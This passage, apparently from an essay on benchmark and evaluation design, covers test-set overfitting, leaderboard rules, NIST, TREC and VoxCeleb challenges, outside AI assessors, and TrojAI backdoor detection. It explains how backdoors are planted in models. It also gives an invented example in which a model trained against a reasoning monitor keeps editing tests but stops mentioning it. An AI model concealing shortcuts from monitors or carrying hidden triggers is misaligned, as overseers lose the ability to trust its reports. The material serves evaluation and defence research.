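*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) tested Dwork and colleagues' claim that Kaggle's contests were clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. It compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and looked most closely at the 34 scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average gap was under 2 points and was about as likely to favour the private score as the public one.

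Five contests had larger gaps. Four had very small test sets, including one whose roughly 4,000 items came from brain recordings of only seven people. In the fifth, the organisers had not split the data at random. The best entries showed more signs of overfitting than the rest, but the effect was small. In an insurance contest with 24,532 submissions, for example, the public scores of the top tenth were about 1 point too high. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test items and question whether limiting test reuse makes results more reliable.

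But Kaggle's entrants knew that the private scores would decide the winner, so they had good reason not to tune their systems to the public ones. Entrants have no such reason when a leaderboard has no final test. Kaggle teams that tuned to the public scores anyway could end up with a lower final rank. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics contest with almost 2,000 participants, in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It came first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the final one.

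Two popular image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, lacked that protection. Researchers had been tuning models on the same images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each benchmark in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on the original test | Accuracy on the new test |
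|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | An early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | The best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | The best model on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed. Later models generally lost fewer points than earlier ones, even though researchers had more time to fit them to the old test. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test.

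Whether later models held up better depends on the measure. On new CIFAR-10 images that nobody had tuned for, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the early network's roughly doubled, from 11.5% to 22.5%. But the best model still made a fifth as many errors as the early one on the new images, so most of the progress was real.

One explanation is that models tend to get the same images wrong. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found, in theory and in experiments, that this similarity lets researchers reuse a test set more times before they overfit to it. If a test happens to contain easy images, all the models score higher, so luck has less influence on which comes first. In the example of 27 systems, a correlation of 0.75 between their errors would halve the overstatement to just under 1 point.

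Blum and Hardt offer another explanation. Researchers who adopt a change only when it clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Large real differences between models also help, because an organiser is then unlikely to mistake a lucky model for a better one.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that the main scientific product of these benchmarks is model rankings, which, unlike the scores themselves, carry over well from one data set to another. Rankings are more useful to researchers choosing between methods than to a company deciding whether to release a model.

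### NIST's online challenges

NIST tried a live leaderboard in late 2013. It gave teams i-vectors (short lists of numbers that summarise a voice) instead of recordings, so that people without experience of audio could take part. *The NIST 2014 Speaker Recognition i-vector Machine Learning Challenge* (Greenberg, Bansé and colleagues, 2014) reports about twice as many participants as in the 2012 evaluation and almost 100 times as many systems. The leading system improved on NIST's baseline by about 38%.

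A language recognition challenge followed in 2015. Teams received 300 labelled i-vectors for each of 50 languages and about 6,500 unlabelled ones for development. They then classified about 6,500 test segments, some of them in other languages. According to Greenberg, Bansé and colleagues (2015), 59 participants made 3,877 submissions, or about 66 each. The preceding language evaluation had received 58 submissions from 22 participants, fewer than three each. The best system improved on the baseline by about 55%. *Summary of the 2015 NIST Language Recognition i-Vector Machine Learning Challenge* (Tong, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) gives slightly lower counts of 56 participants and over 3,700 submissions in four months.

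The format was clearly popular, but it limited what NIST could learn. All teams started from the same i-vectors, so the contest compared ways of classifying them and couldn't show whether a different summary of the sound would have worked better. A 55% improvement over the organiser's baseline also doesn't show that a system beat the best existing one.

The second version of NIST's telephone-speech challenge, which began in August 2020, shows how an organiser can allow many submissions and still check for overfitting. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a hidden test in two parts. The progress set had about 30% of the speakers, and its leaderboard was updated after every submission. The final test set had the rest. Teams had to submit scores for all the trials without knowing which set each trial belonged to, so they couldn't treat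 the two sets differently.

Dividing the test by speaker was important because, if the same people had appeared in both sets, a system tuned to their voices could have kept its advantage on the final test.

Teams could submit up to three times a day, and by the end of 2021, 33 teams had made more than 4,400 submissions. The systems did slightly better on the final test set, whereas serious adaptive overfitting would have made them do worse. NIST suspects that the final set was easier because it included languages with few speakers, which could have hidden a small amount of overfitting. Teams also got some feedback from the final set, because NIST published a leaderboard for it and updated it from time to time.

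A large gap between scores on the two sets can have causes other than adaptive overfitting. In the ASVspoof contest of 2021, the best team on compressed audio did far worse on the final test, but that test also contained genuine recordings from new collections. To measure adaptive overfitting, an organiser needs two sets of the same kind and should test new conditions separately.

### The MS MARCO leaderboard and the blind TREC track

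Text retrieval researchers have used both designs with closely related data. MS MARCO is a collection of real questions from Microsoft's Bing search engine, with millions of web passages and pages to search. Its organisers ran public leaderboards and helped run TREC's Deep Learning track.

| | MS MARCO leaderboards | TREC Deep Learning track |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | At any time, up to two every 30 days | A few per team, by one deadline |
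| Scores | Usually within a couple of days | After the deadline |
| Test queries | The same several thousand throughout | A small new set each year |
| Correct answers | About one labelled document per query | Many judged documents per query, in four grades |
| Earlier submissions | Encrypted | Public after the evaluation |

*Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2022) compares TREC to a game in which all players move at once, and a leaderboard to one in which they take turns and see each other's moves. A team can overfit to a leaderboard even if it rarely submits. Suppose a leading team publishes its code, and ten others rerun it with different random starting values. One of them will probably beat the original by luck, and the next round of teams will build on that version. Sharing code is normally good scientific practice, but in this way it can help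 a whole field fit its systems to one test.

The organisers introduced most of their rules after seeing problems. Some organisations submitted under vague names from throwaway accounts, then asked to have their real names shown if they did well. The organisers now require every team to identify itself, although a team can withhold its name from the public for up to nine months while its paper is under review. They also forbid entries that differ only in minor settings. They encrypt the submitted results because a team could otherwise combine the top entries and take first place without contributing a new idea.

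In *MS MARCO* (2021), Craswell, Mitra and colleagues looked for signs of overfitting on the document leaderboard. They first drew 1,000 new samples from its 5,793 queries, and the top entry stayed first in 91% of them. So its lead was not due to a few lucky queries, but this check can't detect overfitting because every sample came from the same test queries.

A second check used 45 queries from TREC's 2020 track. Every entrant had processed these queries, but the public score had not included them. The top entry's expected rank on them was third or fourth with MS MARCO's labels, depending on the metric, and fifth or sixth with TREC's labels.

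The drop doesn't prove overfitting, because there were only 45 queries and some competing teams may have trained on TREC's labels from the year before. The first-place institution had made only two submissions, while the most active one had made 12. The first-place institution could still have benefited from what other groups had learned from their scores.

The labels differ too. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) argues that an MS MARCO label marks an attempt to find an answer, which may not be the best one. The leaderboards give a system 1 point for a query if it ranks the first labelled document at the top, half a point if it ranks it second, and so on. A system that ranks a better but unlabelled document first and the labelled one second therefore gets only half a point.

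The two designs worked well together when rankers built on BERT, a language model already trained on general text, arrived in January 2019. The passage leaderboard immediately showed a large jump in scores, months before a yearly evaluation could have. Craswell and colleagues at first suspected that these systems had only learned the quirks of MS MARCO's labels. TREC's blind tests, with different judges and more detailed judgments, confirmed a big improvement. Lin, who had criticised the "neural hype" in text retrieval, later withdrew the criticism.

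### Sending the software to the data

Even with a single blind submission, teams normally receive the test questions, which they might study, pass on or train on later. An organiser can avoid this by asking teams to submit their software and running it on a computer the teams can't access. TREC's spam track did this in the 2000s to test filters on private email.

*TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, by Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, describes a later evaluation in which systems had to find nearly all the relevant documents in a collection while asking a reviewer to check as few as possible. Lawyers need to do this when searching a company's email. Each time a system picked a document, a server reported whether that document was relevant. For the sealed part of the test, teams submitted their systems as virtual machines (simulated computers). The organisers ran these without internet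 access on 2.1 million emails from the offices of two Illinois governors and on 800,000 tweets, and gave the teams only summary scores.

One team seemed to have a small lead over the organisers' baseline on the emails of Florida governor Jeb Bush, which teams searched from their own computers, but the lead disappeared on both sealed collections. This may not have been due to tuning, because the sealed collections differed from the Bush emails in other ways. The team's system also took more than a week on the Illinois emails, while the baseline took several hours.

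Only two of the five teams entered the sealed test, both from universities. The two commercial teams relied on people to search and read documents, which isn't possible in a sealed test. Organisers also have to pay for the computing and deal with crashes that the software's developers can't see. In return, they can rerun the same software on next year's test much more cheaply.

Contests on finding backdoors in AI models have also used software submission, but this is harder to arrange for tests of a company's own models. The company won't want to hand over its model, and if the organiser sends questions to the company's servers, the company can record them. The two sides could instead run the test on an isolated computer managed by someone they both trust, with the model's files and the questions deleted afterwards.

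### Private variants and leaked questions

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that AI companies watch closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let companies test several private variants of a model at once without having to release them or reveal their results. Meta did this just before it released its Llama 4 models.

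Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants, and chance spreads their ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-rated one would appear about 20 points better than it is. A company that entered only one model would not get this advantage. The variants may also differ in quality, in which case choosing the best is ordinary product development. To separate luck from quality, the organiser could discard the votes from private testing and rate the released model only on new ones. It should also publish how many variants each company tried.

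New votes would not remove an advantage gained by learning what visitors like. If visitors prefer long, cheerful answers, a company can use its private tests to make its model's answers longer and more cheerful, and new visitors will probably vote for them too.

Leaked test data is a separate problem, because it can raise a model's score even if the team gets no feedback. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70% of new questions of a certain kind, but its training data contained 200 of a test's 1,000 questions, with answers. If it reproduces all 200 answers, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%, even if the team submits only once.

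In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) report that every major language model they had tested contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets. They consider leakage a bigger threat than overfitting to a reused test. Leaks can also come from people. Before one contest on predicting earthquakes, a research paper had described and graphed the test data, and a few teams found and used the paper.

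Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. An organiser would then need new questions for every round, and other researchers could no longer repeat the same test. Sculley and colleagues accept this loss and propose time-limited contests with new tasks, in which all teams compete at once. They all work or have worked at Kaggle, which hosts such contests, but their argument also fits NIST's practice of collecting new recordings for each evaluation.

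Hardt suggests another remedy, which is to train all the models on the same task-specific examples before testing them, so that none has an advantage from earlier preparation. This may work for tests of ability, but it is less suitable for many safety tests because the extra training could change the behaviour the organiser wants to measure.

### Training against a safety signal

A leaderboard entrant may see a few hundred scores, but a developer who uses a safety signal to reward or penalise a model during training can use it millions of times, and training adjusts the model to each result. If the signal comes from a monitor meant to detect misbehaviour, the model can improve its score by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

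In an invented example, a developer tries to stop a model from taking shortcuts, such as editing the tests that its code must pass, by penalising it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. Before this training, the model takes shortcuts in 30% of tasks, and its reasoning mentions them in 20% of tasks and omits them in 10%. Afterwards, the reasoning mentions shortcuts in 5% of tasks and omits them in 22%. Shortcuts have fallen by a tenth, from 30% to 27% of tasks, but anyone who read only the reasoning would think they had fallen by three quarters.

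The same risk applies to any signal that can change while the behaviour stays the same. It is harder for a model to avoid a penalty by concealing wrong actions when the penalty is based on checks of what it did than when it is based on what it admits.

Developers can use one monitor in training and keep another for measurement, much as NIST separates its progress and final test sets. Suppose two monitors each flag 8% of a model's work before training, and after training against the first, the first flags 1% and the second 7%. Most of the apparent improvement is then probably specific to the first monitor. If both rates fall to 1%, the model may have improved, or the monitors may share a weakness, as they would if both read only the model's written reasoning. Developers also have to keep the second monitor out of the development process. If they keep retraining until it stops flagging the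 model's work, they are selecting models by its score and will need a third monitor to find out whether the models behave any better.

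## Rules and rewards that shape what teams do

NIST does not allow the company that does best in one of its speaker evaluations to advertise the fact. It treats the evaluations as research rather than product tests, and its rules limit both what a team can gain from a good result and lose from a bad one. TREC has similar rules.

| | Speaker evaluation, 2024 | TREC |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with other teams | Allowed by name only with the other team's written consent | Not allowed by name for individual tests; other comparisons need a significance test |
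| Publicity | No advertising of a team's standing, and no claim that NIST endorses a system | No advertisements, and no press releases to national or international media |
| Describing the system | A written report and a workshop talk, both compulsory | A paper, which other participants can read before the public |
| Breaking the rules | Exclusion until the team commits to complying | Possible exclusion from future rounds |

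NIST also leaves team names out of the charts it publishes after a speaker evaluation. A team may identify its own result on a chart but not anyone else's.

NIST's *Agreement Concerning Dissemination of TREC Results*, which every participating organisation must sign, says that incomplete or inaccurate claims could damage participants' reputations and discourage them from returning. The rules also make it safer to experiment, since a team that expects public embarrassment for a poor result has good reason to enter a cautious variant of last year's system. NIST's *How to TREC* tells newcomers that there is "no such thing as 'winning' TREC". According to NIST's *TREC Statement on Product Testing and Advertising*, companies may enter a research prototype instead of their product, or weaken one part of a system to study another, so a low score can come from a useful experiment and a public ranking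 would mislead buyers.

A score shows that a system worked, but the compulsory report and talk explain how it was made, which other researchers need to know to build on it.

Under these rules, outsiders such as a bank choosing a voice-checking product can't learn from NIST's charts which supplier did well. Teams may publish their own results, but those with poor results can choose not to, so the published papers probably make the typical entry look better than it was.

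### How good methods get noticed

The rules can protect a team that tries something new, but they can't make other researchers pay attention. Most of the field overlooked eigen-channel compensation in 2004 and adopted it only after a leading entry used it successfully in 2006. According to Matějka and colleagues, Niko Brümmer had first entered it after working with Patrick Kenny, who had introduced the more elaborate joint factor analysis a year earlier. The 2006 entry, which Brümmer made jointly with the Brno group, showed that eigen-channel compensation could replace several older corrections. Most researchers became interested in joint factor analysis only after that.

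An organiser could shorten such delays by analysing results by method as well as by team. For example, teams could submit scores with and without their main new component. At the workshop, the organiser could then present the components that helped most, regardless of how the full entries ranked.

The next big advance, the i-vector, spread faster, helped by long workshops at which researchers from several groups worked together. At one of these, at Johns Hopkins University in the summer of 2008, Najim Dehak began using joint factor analysis to summarise recordings. Dehak later found that the part of the model that was supposed to describe only the telephone and line still helped to identify speakers. This led to the i-vector, which describes the speaker, telephone and line in a single summary. The first paper on it appeared in 2009. By the summer of 2010, when Brno hosted NIST's workshop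 and a speaker recognition conference, i-vectors were the dominant method, although the journal article that researchers usually cite was still awaiting publication.

I-vectors performed very well from the start, so the workshops can't be the only reason they spread quickly. But eigen-channel compensation had also performed very well in 2004, so how quickly a method spreads seems to depend partly on who hears about it.

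People outside the conference have also used ideas from TREC papers. Rowe and colleagues describe how Eric Brewer, an assistant professor at Berkeley, asked around in about 1994 for experts on search. Colleagues pointed him to a formula that William Cooper, also of Berkeley, had published at TREC, and Brewer used it as the basis of the Inktomi search engine.

### What TREC was worth to researchers

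NIST commissioned a study in which Rowe and colleagues tried to estimate TREC's value between 1991 and 2009. Most of what TREC provides has no market price, so they used an online survey to ask researchers what it had been worth to their organisations. They received 404 responses and based their estimates on the 93 from people who said they worked for US organisations.

The survey used a bidding game. It calculated an opening figure for each respondent and asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much. A "yes" led to a higher figure and a "no" to a lower one. The formula was

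figure = years of use × (membership fee + share × number of researchers × yearly cost of a researcher)

The fee was roughly what an organisation would pay to join a data supplier such as the Linguistic Data Consortium, about $200,000 for a company and $20,000 for a university. A researcher cost about $146,000 a year, and the share began at 50%. A company with ten search researchers and ten years of use would therefore be shown about $9.3 million first. The next figure would be $12.2 million if the respondent accepted and $5.7 million if not.

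In 2009 dollars, the study estimated the total cost at about $30 million, nearly all of it for running TREC. It estimated the benefits at $105 million for the organisations that responded, or $153 million when extrapolated to include those that didn't. With future amounts discounted by 7% a year, the benefits were 3.35 and 5.07 times the costs, respectively.

These ratios are much less certain than they look. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the opening figure can influence the final answer, and that many people probably responded because TREC had helped them. Valuations from 13 US search and software companies ranged from $0.1 million to $27.6 million, and the highest valuation alone equals about a quarter of all reported benefits.

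The costs also leave out participants' labour. Rowe and colleagues reasoned that participants would have spent the time on research anyway, and that some respondents had probably already subtracted it from the benefits they reported. For participants, they counted only workshop fees and travel, which came to just under $1 million, enough for about 550 trips. If each trip followed three months' extra work by one researcher, labour would add about $20 million. The ratio of reported benefits to costs, before discounting, would then fall from 3.5 to 2.1.

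On the other hand, the total excludes benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, which by the study's estimate saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours. Rowe and colleagues considered this estimate too subjective to convert into money.

The survey is better evidence that researchers found TREC useful than of any particular rate of return. Of those who had used TREC's test collections, 85% called them very important to their research, while 55% of those who had attended a workshop said the same of the workshops. The survey doesn't show how much the publication rules contributed.

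### Why teams combine many systems

Teams in speaker evaluations often enter a combination of systems, known as a fusion. A simple way to fuse two systems is to add their scores with weights chosen on development data:

combined score = w₀ + w₁ × (first system's score) + w₂ × (second system's score)

The gain depends on whether the systems make different mistakes. In the invented example below, the first system has an equal error rate of 16%. All scores are normally distributed, and the weights are the best possible.

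| Second system | Its own equal error rate | Combined equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good, with unrelated errors | 16% | 8% |
| Equally good, with similar errors (a correlation of 0.8) | 16% | 15% |
| Much weaker, with unrelated errors | 31% | 13% |

When a team combines systems, a weak one that makes different errors helps more than a strong one that makes similar errors. Matějka and colleagues saw this in 2006, when the worst of the three main approaches in their joint entry combined well with the other two. That approach used the adjustments that a speech recogniser makes for each speaker, and the Brno group included it again in its 2008 entry.

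Fusion therefore gives teams a reason to keep working on unusual methods that can't yet compete alone. But it also rewards them for combining many systems, so an entry takes more computation to run and it's hard to tell which part produced the result. Teams may be able to get most of the benefit without fusion, since the best single systems in NIST's 2016 evaluation did nearly as well as the combinations. A separate ranking for single systems would reward a team for improving one method.

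### Prizes and public rankings

The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge, held every year from 2019 to 2023, did much of what NIST's rules forbid. It published a leaderboard, named winners and awarded prizes. But like NIST, it required teams to explain their work, and only those that submitted a technical report could win. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (Huh, Chung and colleagues, 2024) reviews all five rounds.

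The organisers made the test harder nearly every year by adding speech from films, pairs of recordings in languages other than English, recordings of one person made years apart, and different people recorded against the same background noise. They also included the 2019 trials in every later test, so the winners' equal error rates on those trials can be compared directly from year to year.

| Year | Winner with the common training set | Winner with any training data |
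|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.42% | 1.26% |
| 2020 | 0.83% | 0.80% |
| 2021 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 2022 | 0.90% | 0.69% |
| 2023 | 0.58% | 0.47% |

Errors fell by more than half in two years. After that, winners using the common training set made no further progress on these trials, although later teams were also preparing for the harder trials. Some of the remaining errors were due to labelling mistakes by the organisers. The top two teams of 2022 and 2023 all got the same 16 target trials wrong, and 12 of these were mislabelled, in most cases because a celebrity's sibling appeared in the same videos.

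Participation grew until 2021 even though the results were ranked publicly, and then declined. Nobody knows which teams would have entered if the results had been anonymous.

The ranks often meant little. In 2023 the top two entries using the common training set had error rates of 0.58% and 0.59% on the 2019 trials. Huh and colleagues calculated 95% intervals whose average width was about 24% of the error rate, so the true rate behind a measured 0.58% could be anywhere from about 0.51% to 0.65%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treated trials as independent although many involved the same speakers. In 2022 the runner-up had a lower equal error rate on the full test than the winner, both with the common training set and with any data, so a different metric could have changed who won.

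Every winner combined several models. Huh and colleagues advise future organisers to require results for individual models as well.

### Do common tests narrow a field?

Critics of shared benchmarks argue that teams working on the same data settle on methods that suit it and neglect others. The VoxCeleb challenges offer some support for this. Huh and colleagues report that the basic method hardly changed after 2019. Winners fed a picture of the sound's frequencies into a convolutional network (a design borrowed from image recognition), trained it in much the same way on altered copies of the recordings, then adjusted and combined the scores. In a separate contest on identifying who speaks when, every winner cut the audio into short pieces and grouped similar voices. This works poorly when people talk over each other, and researchers had already developed alternatives that handle overlapping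 speech better.

The data was narrow too. By an automatic estimate, about 84% of the first VoxCeleb collection and 53% of the second were in English. The common training set was 61% male, and the winning 2023 system trained on that set had an equal error rate of 0.57% for men and 0.69% for women. Huh and colleagues think the imbalance caused the gap, but they didn't test this by training on balanced data.

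Text retrieval has also depended heavily on one source of data. In the survey by Rowe and colleagues, 91 of the 93 US respondents had used TREC's test collections, and 70 had published papers based on them. These shares are probably too high for the whole field, because the survey was sent to the mailing lists of TREC and a professional society. But 44 respondents had also used the collections for tasks that TREC had never studied, so sharing data didn't confine them to TREC's questions.

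The history of NIST's speaker evaluations is the best evidence against the critics. Teams faced a common test for decades and still moved from eigen-channel compensation to joint factor analysis, i-vectors and x-vectors. At any one time, though, most used much the same method. For example, the Brno group and its partners still relied entirely on i-vector systems in their final 2016 entry.

The VoxCeleb recipe may also have lasted because it suited the data best. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, generally need more training data than convolutional networks, and the common training set had only 5,994 speakers. When teams could use any data, the 2022 winner added features from large pre-trained speech models and reached an equal error rate of 1.21% on that year's test, compared with 1.49% for its entry trained on the common set. The team had also collected more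 recordings, so the pre-trained models may not account for the whole gain.

Organisers can quickly redirect research by changing the task, but teams may still use similar methods. In 2020 the VoxCeleb organisers added a contest in which teams had to train without being told who was speaking. The winner had an equal error rate of 2.26% on the 2019 trials. A year later the best entry reached 1.49%, nearly as good as the 2019 winner that had trained with the speakers' names. The organisers ended the contest after these two rounds, partly because most teams were using similar techniques.

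### AI developers and outside assessors

A university group loses little by doing badly in a speaker evaluation, but an AI developer could lose customers over a poor safety score and can use a good one in its marketing. This gives the developer a commercial reason to choose tests that suit its model, publish only the best results, and credit safety work for score gains that came from the model's greater general ability.

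NIST's publication rules would work well for a contest between methods of detecting misbehaviour, where researchers need to be free to try methods that may fail, but not for tests of models already on sale, because the public needs to know which company's model failed. Such tests also need tighter control over submissions than TREC, which lets companies enter prototypes, because a developer could enter a more cautious model than the one it sells. The organiser would have to test the public version or verify that the submitted model is the same.

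Exclusion is also a weaker threat in this setting. Research teams want to return because they get new data and see each other's work, but a company that expects a bad result may be glad to stay away. Companies may also object to describing their systems. Rowe and colleagues suggest that fear of revealing trade secrets is one reason US search and software companies attended TREC workshops in fewer years than US universities did (3.3 on average, compared with 4.2).

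AI companies have so far relied mostly on their own tests, with outsiders adding to them. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and describes them as a supplement to its own. For GPT-5, outside teams studied deception, offensive hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods, among other risks. Letting outside teams use their own methods may reveal problems that a standard test would miss, but it makes it hard to compare one company's results with another's.

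An assessor embedded in a company can see much more than an outsider who only sends questions to a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, drew on one exercise in which embedded assessors tried to defeat a company's safeguards for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also got access to the participating companies' most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and the companies told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

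Approval of this kind can protect trade secrets without distorting the findings, but it can also hide bad news. Suppose assessors examine 20 models and find serious problems in 8. If the companies allow publication of all 12 clean reports but only 2 of the other 8, the public will see problems in 2 of 14 models, or 14%, when the assessors found them in 40%. Even if every report is published, a company could remove the evidence that makes a finding convincing, or delay a report until the model has been on sale for months.

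Assessors can limit the damage by agreeing on terms before they start. A contract could restrict deletions to specific kinds of secret, set a deadline for publication, and let the assessors say publicly that something important is missing. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, including internal documents and interviews with key employees. The marks show readers which conclusions they have to take on trust because they can't check the evidence.

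Access may be a bigger obstacle than money. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, more than TREC had cost in its first 19 years, even after adjusting for inflation. A month earlier it had outlined the access outside researchers might need to investigate why an AI agent acted against people's intentions. Only the AI companies can grant that access, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. NIST is in a stronger position with its research teams, because it can exclude any one of them and still run the evaluation.

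## Shared tasks already run on AI safety problems

TrojAI, the Trojan Detection Challenge and NIST's GenAI evaluation are mainly contests between detectors, like the speaker recognition evaluations. The detectors look for hidden backdoors in AI models or try to tell machine-written text from human writing. AILuminate instead grades chatbots, so their developers can train them to do well on it.

### TrojAI: finding backdoors in withheld models

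The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began TrojAI in 2020. The name comes from "trojan", another word for a backdoor. IARPA had in mind a buyer who gets a finished AI model from an outside developer and can't inspect how the developer trained it. A detector had to examine the model and give the probability that it contained a backdoor.

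NIST led the testing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says that the organisers trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. Around 70% of the models classified images or did older language tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Only 194 belonged to the rounds on large language models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

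The organisers planted a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a coloured shape to some training pictures and changing their labels. The model then learned to misclassify pictures whenever the shape appeared, for example by labelling one traffic sign as another. Some shapes worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. Other triggers tinted the whole picture, so detectors that searched for a small patch had trouble finding them.

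In most rounds, NIST published a training set of models and withheld a test set and a holdout set. Teams packaged their detectors as software, and NIST ran it on the test set without internet access. A team could submit about every 12 hours and saw its scores on a public leaderboard. NIST used the holdout set to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set.

Each test item was a trained model, and even a simple image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on a powerful graphics processor. The image round of February 2021 had 288 test models. If half had backdoors, a detector would have to miss about a fifth of those 144 to produce the 30 errors needed for a reasonably precise estimate of its miss rate.

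NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the same measure as the log loss in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. The target in early rounds was 0.345, half the score for always answering 50%. Suppose a detector gives a probability of 99.9% to the correct answer for 95 models out of 100, and to the wrong answer for the other five. Its cross-entropy is 0.346, so it just misses the target. If the team limits its probabilities to between 5% and 95%, the score improves to 0.20, although the detector still classifies every model the same way.

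Teams soon learned this trick and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, so NIST eventually made the area under the ROC curve (AUC) its main metric. The choice of metric could affect the ranking. Among the better detectors in the February 2021 round, one team's averaged a cross-entropy of 0.326 and an AUC of 0.902, while another's averaged 0.368 and 0.912. The first team did better on cross-entropy, where lower is better, and the second did better on AUC.

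Scoring by AUC removed the reward for adjusting probabilities, but also the reward for setting a good threshold, which a buyer inspecting a single model would need. The detection cost from NIST's speaker evaluations would have kept the reward for a good threshold.

### TrojAI detectors on unfamiliar backdoors

The organisers had the teams' software, so they could run old detectors on new models and new detectors on old ones. They did this with three image rounds, from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. The clearest improvement came from a team of researchers from the company Perspecta and from Purdue and Rutgers universities.

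| Round in which the team submitted the detectors | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Good | Slightly better than poor | Poor |
| December 2020 | Good for several detectors | Good | Poor |
| February 2021 | Good for some detectors | Fair for some detectors | Good |

The team's later detectors worked on a wider range of models. But the team had already worked with the older rounds when it built these detectors, so their success there is weak evidence that they would catch unfamiliar backdoors. Running older detectors on newer models is a better test, and none of the team's 2020 detectors did well on the February 2021 models. Other teams' detectors were often more specialised. For instance, some detectors from the research institute SRI did well on the February 2021 models but poorly on both earlier rounds.

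The organisers also compared three teams' scores on the training, test and holdout sets in the February 2021 round. Detectors often did better on the training set than on the other two, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set. Frequent access to scores therefore caused little overfitting to the test set, as in most Kaggle contests. The larger problem was that all three sets contained the same kinds of backdoor.

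Another experiment tested detectors on models that NIST had left out of the official rounds because their backdoors didn't work reliably enough. On a question-answering task from 2023, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. The results were worse for large language models. Four teams' detectors had achieved a perfect AUC in a 2024 round in which every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, but on models with less reliable backdoors their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

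The perfect scores had come from only 12 test models. If six had backdoors, a detector that caught all six could still have a true miss rate of almost 40%, at 95% confidence. The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. The organisers had trained each model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, and once a model produced the first word of the phrase, it would often produce the rest. A detector could look for this sign of memorisation, which a more careful attacker might avoid leaving.

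Reese and colleagues report a related effect with simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect active backdoors. The classifiers' best AUCs averaged 0.998 when the organisers had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. An organiser who plants backdoors in only one way may therefore measure how easy that method is to detect.

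Detectors also flagged some clean models as backdoored because those models had accidentally learned misleading associations, such as linking cows with grass. The organisers tried to reduce these false alarms by using accurate models that were hard to fool, but they never eliminated them.

From 2022 TrojAI also tested methods for removing backdoors. Its main metric was

fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success rate removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

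For a clean model, NIST set the first term to 1. A method that does nothing therefore scores 1 on every clean model and 0 on every backdoored one, so it averages 0.5 on an even mix. On a late-2024 leaderboard for language models, the highest score was 0.52, and NIST's example program scored 0.45. Without the score for doing nothing on the same models, a reader could think a method scoring 0.52 half works.

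Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem, and that detectors needed substantial rework for each new kind of task. NIST warns on the leaderboard page that a score applies only to the dataset used and doesn't indicate a detector's general quality.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge ran at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, a paper on the first contest, describes five tracks over two rounds. The first round had separate tracks for detecting backdoors, predicting the wrong label a backdoor would cause, reconstructing the trigger, and making backdoors that are hard to detect. The models were image classifiers, as in TrojAI's early rounds. At most 18 teams entered the detection track, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a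 paper on a later contest by the European Space Agency.

In 2023 the organisers hid 1,000 triggers in a single language model. They told teams which harmful outputs the triggers produced, gave them some of the triggers as examples, and asked them to find the rest. One metric, recall, measured how closely the teams' guesses matched the wording of the real triggers. The other measured how often the guesses produced the harmful outputs.

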